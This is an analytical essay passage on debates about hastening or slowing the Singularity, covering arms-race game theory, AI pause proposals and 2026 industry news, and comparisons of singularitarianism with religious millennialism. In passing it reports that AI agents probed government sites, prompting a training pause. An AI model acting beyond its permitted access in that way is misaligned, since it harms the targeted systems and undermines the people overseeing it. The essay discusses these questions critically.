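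Yudkowsky had already given his own reasons in the *Principles*, and they are more surprising, because he was sure that nanotechnology would lead to a short war across the whole planet. He still opposed any attempt to ban or regulate it, for four reasons:

- Some people loved AI and dreaded nanotechnology, and others felt the reverse. If each group tried to suppress the other's favourite, they would only sabotage one another.
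- If democracies banned a technology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead.
- Fear would spread. A law on the safety of nanotechnology would soon become a law on everything, AI included.
- He couldn't be sure that he understood what he was suppressing. AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

The second reason is the strongest, and Joy's own example supports it, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Yudkowsky did think it acceptable for governments to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once somebody had developed them. The third reason explains why people who wanted AI should fear regulation, but not why regulation would be bad. The last is a good argument for humility, but it applies at least as well to people hurrying to create a mind that nobody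 could switch off.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation, and suggested that the project might have to move to Australia or even China. He still wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrived. He hoped to speed up educational AI, which would help people adapt, and to avoid speeding up applications that would cause mass unemployment. Bostrom later recommended something similar on a larger scale, trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This is more practical than Joy's proposal, since it helps even if it delays a dangerous technology by only a few years.

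Others thought caution was itself the danger. A later forum post, *Why safety is not safe*, observes that whole civilisations have declined for reasons still poorly understood. In the past another civilisation could carry on, but a global one may have no outsiders left to take over, so the post recommends progress as fast as possible. This is a fair warning about stagnation, but if people barely understand what ruins civilisations, they can't rule out haste as one of the causes.

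### When both sides hurry

Vinge's worst case was a sudden takeoff during an arms race. He thought even weapons of mass destruction would do little to slow technical progress, but he counted such a race among the few developments that would be truly deadly.

Shulman (2011) discussed the same worry more academically. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people might be able to produce an intelligence explosion but choose to slow or restrict the work because of the danger. Shulman pointed out that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military superiority, which would give governments a reason to pursue even very dangerous research. He proposed looking for lessons in the history of nuclear weapons.

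An invented example shows how two rivals can both hurry when neither wants to. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to each, surviving after the other wins is worth 40, and extinction is worth 0. If both are careful, each is equally likely to win, and humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If only one hurries, that one wins, and humanity's chance of survival falls to 70%. If both hurry, it falls to 50%, and either may win. The first rival's expected payoffs are then as follows.

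| First rival | Second rival is careful | Second rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 | 28 |
| Hurries | 70 | 35 |

Each rival does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and each ends up with 35, though each would have had 63 if both had waited. This can happen even if neither is stupid or mistaken about the danger.

But suppose each rival thinks it just as good if the other wins. Either victory is then worth 100 to both, so only survival matters. A careful rival can expect 90 or 70, depending on what the other does, and a hurried one 70 or 50, so neither has a reason to race. Yudkowsky had asked singularitarians to value one another's success as their own. He wanted them to hurry for other reasons, but this attitude would also have made it easy for them to slow down together, though governments and companies rarely feel that way about their competitors.

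### From a six-month pause to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* called the letter "ethically ruinous", arguing that the delay would kill people who could have been saved by drugs AI helped discover.

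This is the old argument from the death toll, but with better medicine in place of the end of death, so delay would lead to far fewer deaths. Suppose that the drugs would have prevented 1% of the world's 60 million or so deaths a year. A six-month delay would then lead to about 300,000 deaths. That is a serious loss, but in a world of eight billion people, the pause would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 27,000. The letter also asked laboratories only to stop training larger systems, so they could have kept using the ones they had, and the death toll from the pause would probably have been lower.

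In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for restraint in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step alone, that Altman had agreed and promised to match it, and that Musk had posted "Dario is right".

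The first step is the only one of the three that a company can take without its rivals, and it doesn't require anybody to slow down. Anthropic knew from experience how difficult it is to slow down alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company in February dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same reasoning leads both rivals in the example to 35.

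ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and cited Meta's own delay as an example. He would be right if every company voluntarily delayed its dangerous products. But a company that delays one product while a competitor releases another may find it harder to delay the next one.

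The American government mostly favoured speed. In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reported the president's promise on 29 September. On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for it and China to tell each other about AI incidents. The channel wouldn't slow either country down, but it might leave them less dependent on spying than the two states in Vinge's worst case.

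More and Yudkowsky would have recognised most of this. People still object that people will die during a delay and that somebody less careful will go ahead anyway. But in 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to hurry towards AI to escape a different technology, whereas by 2026 the executives were worried about AI itself. They also had systems that outsiders could examine, which nobody had when Joy proposed his inspections.

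Some of the delays had a definite purpose too. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Such a pause is easier to defend than a six-month pause chosen in advance, because it lasts as long as the safeguards take to put in place. But the company loses money every day it waits, and it also decides when the safeguards are good enough, unless the outside evaluators can overrule it.

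## Is this a religious debate in technical language?

People were arguing about whether to hasten the end of the world long before computers existed. A coming day that will abolish death, a few people who see it approaching, and a sacrifice that may be needed first are all religious themes, especially in millennialism, the belief that a sudden and total change will soon replace the present order with a much better one. The participants in Hanson's 1998 discussion themselves raised the suspicion that the Singularity is just the latest version of this belief. If it is, perhaps nobody has to take the arguments about doubling times seriously.

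### What the participants noticed

David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hope for a higher state of being. Most people who sought that state had turned to prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline. In the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill, an approach Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, 1950s promoters of nuclear power, enthusiasts for space colonies, and people who believed that encryption and anonymity would bring everyone complete freedom. He thought such dreams often came with contempt for the society of the day, which he saw as often unkind to bright philosophers and nerds.

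Brin then said that he himself believed in a coming Singularity, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people had to become saner and wiser quickly to survive. But that need is not evidence that the change will happen, since the people on his own list also needed something they did not get.

Damien Broderick thought it a pity that the dates for the Singularity fell so close to those that the superstitious had proposed for the end of the world. Max More wrote that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that such an attractive idea deserved critical examination. He then examined it with arguments about research and economics. He seems right to have treated the resemblance to religion as a reason to check the argument and not as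 a refutation of it.

Yudkowsky was less wary of religious language. He offered "Techno-Rapture" and "Final Dawn" as other names for the stage he called Transcend. (Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture, in which God lifts the faithful up to heaven.) He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last before the Earth and Sun became computing elements. His T-shirts were printed with "Singularity 2005", which he explained was a target, not a prediction.

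The names may have been half a joke. He also set out his main claims as numbered facts, which is a worse sign. His excuse was that English has no word for "informed guess", but it has several, and a reader can't tell from a numbered fact how sure he was of it.

In his reply to Brin, Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was at least self-deceiving, and his own bias made him wary of Yudkowsky's pairing of "good" with "inevitable".

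### Did the discussion have to stop?

Anders Sandberg worried that the religious version of the Singularity led people to end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after it, much as believers end them with "It is the Will of God". Those who also saw the Singularity as destiny felt helpless, and Max More called them "passive singularitarians".

Hanson complained that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many smart people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would follow the Singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied that he liked such speculation, and that it would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft.

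Damien Sullivan had seen nothing to suggest that belief in Powers with thoughts forever beyond human understanding was "anything more than religious faith". He compared a Power and a person to two computers, one with far more memory and speed than the other. He saw no reason to expect a difference in kind, like the one between a computer and a wristwatch.

In a post included in Finney et al., Hal Finney took up the popular comparison in which posthumans are to people as people are to insects. He pointed out that insects cope with humans fairly well. A butterfly understands nothing about people but instinctively avoids large animals, and fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise predict a few simple things about a Power without following its thoughts. Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics would still apply. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the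 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a superhuman machine couldn't build one.

None of this shows that people could predict the choices that would matter most to them. A butterfly can avoid people and still have no defence against pesticide. But the arguments do show that there was something to discuss. Vinge also conceded more than prophets usually do, admitting that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds in a general way.

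### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies for living in it. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics, above all those of Moravec and Kurzweil. In these books, people suffer because biological minds learn slowly, forget and die, and they escape by uploading themselves into a virtual world.

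Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, found a form of resurrection in Moravec and Kurzweil's expectation that future minds will simulate the dead so closely that the copies will be as good as the originals. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, found a similar sequence of events in which technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then replaces biological life, much as Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem.

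The parallels are striking, but they fit the books Geraci chose much better than they fit the extropians' debate as a whole. Vinge didn't promise a world purified of evil, and he thought humanity might be destroyed. Hanson's uploads work for barely enough to live on, which is unlike most ideas of heaven. In 1998 Yudkowsky was ready to bring about the new world and be killed by it, a fate few believers in an apocalypse expect for themselves.

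Geraci thought these beliefs mattered whether or not the predictions were accurate, because popular science books influence which robots people fund and how they use them. He didn't present the resemblance to religion as a refutation. He contrasted the West with Japan, where in Shinto, manufactured objects can have spiritual power, as trees and rivers do. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In this tradition, a robot can be sacred without anyone having to leave their body behind. Moravec's story is therefore one interpretation of the machines among others, and it goes beyond the trend in hardware.

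In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci did doubt the predictions, but for other reasons: the apocalypses predicted in prophetic books have tended not to happen, and a machine that answers e-mail is a long way from a godlike one. The second reason is somewhat weaker now that machines do much harder work than answering e-mail.

### Four dangers

James Hughes, a sociologist who helped to run the World Transhumanist Association (and not the Paul Hughes who argued with Yudkowsky), criticised millennialism from inside the movement. Few of the association's members were conventionally religious. In a 2007 survey, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention. But he thought that secular people could still fall into millennialist habits. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists the four that Hughes warned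 about, and the debate contains examples of them all:

- **Utopian optimism.** The young Yudkowsky answered "of course" when he asked whether the Powers would be ethical.
- **Apocalyptic pessimism.** He later expected nanotechnology to destroy the world unless an AI arrived first.
- **Fatalist passivity.** This is the helplessness that Sandberg described.
- **Exclusive messianism.** Yudkowsky thought he could personally bring the Singularity about.

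Hughes later called the Singularity Institute messianic too, and described its plan to build a machine that would protect humanity as magical thinking. "Messianic" is a fair description of the institute's early years. But whether the plan was magical thinking depends on whether the machine would work, which a comparison with messiahs can't show.

Hughes didn't want people to stop hoping or worrying. In the abstract of his essay *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), he writes that people can "tap millennialism's energy without being led astray by it".

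Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, applied the same warnings to his own church. He argued that scripture gives precedent for treating prophecies of disaster as warnings, meant to make people work to prevent it. In the story of Jonah, for example, Nineveh repents and God spares it. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* connects hopes for AI with postmillennialism, in which people create the golden age themselves. Religious belief therefore doesn't have to make people passive.

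*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of how beliefs about the end of the world affect people's responses to threats such as climate change and AI. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. If faith in unstoppable technology has the same effect, Sandberg was right to worry. It may not have that effect, though, because people may feel freer to interfere with engineers than with God.

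### Does it displace politics?

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought the main damage was political. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), he argued that transhumanists had renamed the attributes of God. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became "superlongevity", and perfect benevolence became "superabundance". He added that theologians have never reconciled the original attributes with one another. For instance, a being that can do anything seems unable to know in advance everything that will happen.

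That difficulty doesn't apply to machines. A superintelligence only has to be much more capable than people, which is a coherent idea. Carrico accepted that no technology could be literally godlike. His better argument is that people have to secure knowledge, medical care and shared wealth together through politics. Someone excited by the prospect of a machine delivering them all may lose interest in that work, at a time when there are "so many basic needs to fulfill".

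In a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Carrico quoted and answered a defence by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco. Prisco argued that nothing is supernatural, so minds are machines, and that he is therefore the information in his brain, which engineers will one day be able to upload. He didn't expect this in his lifetime, so he had signed up to be frozen, on the grounds that any finite probability is better than zero.

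Carrico replied that a thing can be natural without being a machine, and that information always needs some material to carry it. Both points are true, but neither rules out uploading, because a computer is material too. Prisco's last step is also weak, because a tiny chance may not be worth what people give up for it. Carrico did not object to such hopes as a private pleasure, as long as nobody mistook them for science or public deliberation.

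Carrico's political charge fits some of the extropians. Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list excluded debate about whether the Singularity was desirable, and many on the main list thought governments could only get in the way. The charge doesn't fit Hanson's proposal to tax uploads or Moravec's plan for public pensions paid by robot companies. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed with Carrico that superlative talk was nonsensical and harmful, but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

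Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres made a broader charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies motivate much of the current effort to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that the ideologies descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people involved. In their view, companies also use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

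Transhumanism does have a connection with eugenics. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a prominent eugenicist, and Brin had put eugenics on his list in 1998. James Hughes answers that almost all present-day transhumanists insist on reproductive freedom and consider selective breeding a foolish distraction. The history is also limited as an argument against a prediction, since the statistics of correlation are still valid even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed them while promoting eugenics.

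People can inherit values without noticing. Members of a movement that ranks minds by intelligence should ask where that habit came from, especially if some of them think lesser minds should make way for greater ones. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, Ali makes a related complaint that Geraci's work examined religion but not race.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems for defined tasks. This is probably their most useful argument, and it doesn't depend on any link between AI research and eugenics.

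### What the resemblance proves

In the comments on Carrico's post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), "Utilitarian" pointed out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives. Their motives can't show which treatment works, so critics have to examine the substance of singularitarian claims. A commenter called jimf replied that nobody inside the movement was doing this impartially, because the movement was a cult whose leader nobody could challenge. Utilitarian named nine prominent figures, several of whom criticised one another, and couldn't identify a single guru. The extropians' list supports Utilitarian, since Bostrom, Hanson and Sullivan repeatedly contradicted Yudkowsky there.

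Still, the resemblance does weaken one kind of evidence. Suppose that a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone considers how many people believe it. If true claims of this kind win a devoted following 60% of the time and false ones 10%, the following raises the chance to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

Now suppose that the claim also promises an end to death, so that it wins a following 90% of the time if true and 80% if false. The chance is then

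(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

The figures are invented, but they show that the religious explanation can make the believers' enthusiasm nearly worthless as evidence without lowering the chance below what the other evidence supports.

Critics also point to failed prophecies. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, cites a list of more than 200 public predictions that the world would end. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who claim to know the date. They are weaker evidence that the world is safe, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

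A fear of fanaticism can lead to better practical advice. jimf quoted Bertrand Russell's principle that people should act on what is probably true, but hold back if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell's example was burning heretics. Utilitarian objected that this principle would rule out giving to cancer research, since one person's gift will probably change nothing. But a wasted gift is not a disaster, so Russell would have allowed it. His principle counts heavily against building a mind that might kill everyone on the basis of a moral theory.

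### Telling a forecast from a faith

Singularitarians have offered their own test, a list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture that was in Wikipedia's article on singularitarianism by 2012. According to the list, the Singularity rests on evidence, has an uncertain outcome, depends on what people do, gives insiders no privileges, and involves no revenge on unbelievers. Some of the best-known texts fail this test. In Yudkowsky's 1998 comment, the Singularity comes to every species that survives. Den Otter's plan was entirely about privileges for insiders, and in Moravec's future the Exes may eat anyone who leaves Earth late.

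Four differences between a forecast and a faith are fairly easy to check. A forecaster says what would count against the prediction, allows for other outcomes, explains how people's choices affect the result, and doesn't treat the prediction as a reason to approve of that result.

| Text | Says what would count against it | Allows for other outcomes | Makes the result depend on people | Keeps "will happen" apart from "good" |
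|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 and 1998 | Yes, with dates and signs to watch for | Yes, including no Singularity | Partly | Yes |
| Hanson on uploads, 1994 | Partly | Yes, it begins with an "if" | Yes | Yes |
| More's comment, 1998 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky's comment, 1998 | No | Only extinction | Hardly | No |
| Kurzweil, 2001 to 2005 | Yes, with dated trends | Few | Hardly | Rarely |
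| Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, 2001 | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky appears twice, with very different results. He expected a superintelligence both times, but by 2001 he thought its makers had to get something right. Kurzweil does well on dates but badly on most of the rest, because he insisted that his trends had continued unhindered through wars and depressions.

A prediction can pass these tests and still be false. Vinge passes nearly all of them, but he might be wrong about the date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't fatalistic, because it argues that the outcome depends on whether people build the machine. But Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly as certain of what would follow as Yudkowsky was in 1998, and a sceptical reader could fairly ask what an AI would have to do to change their minds.
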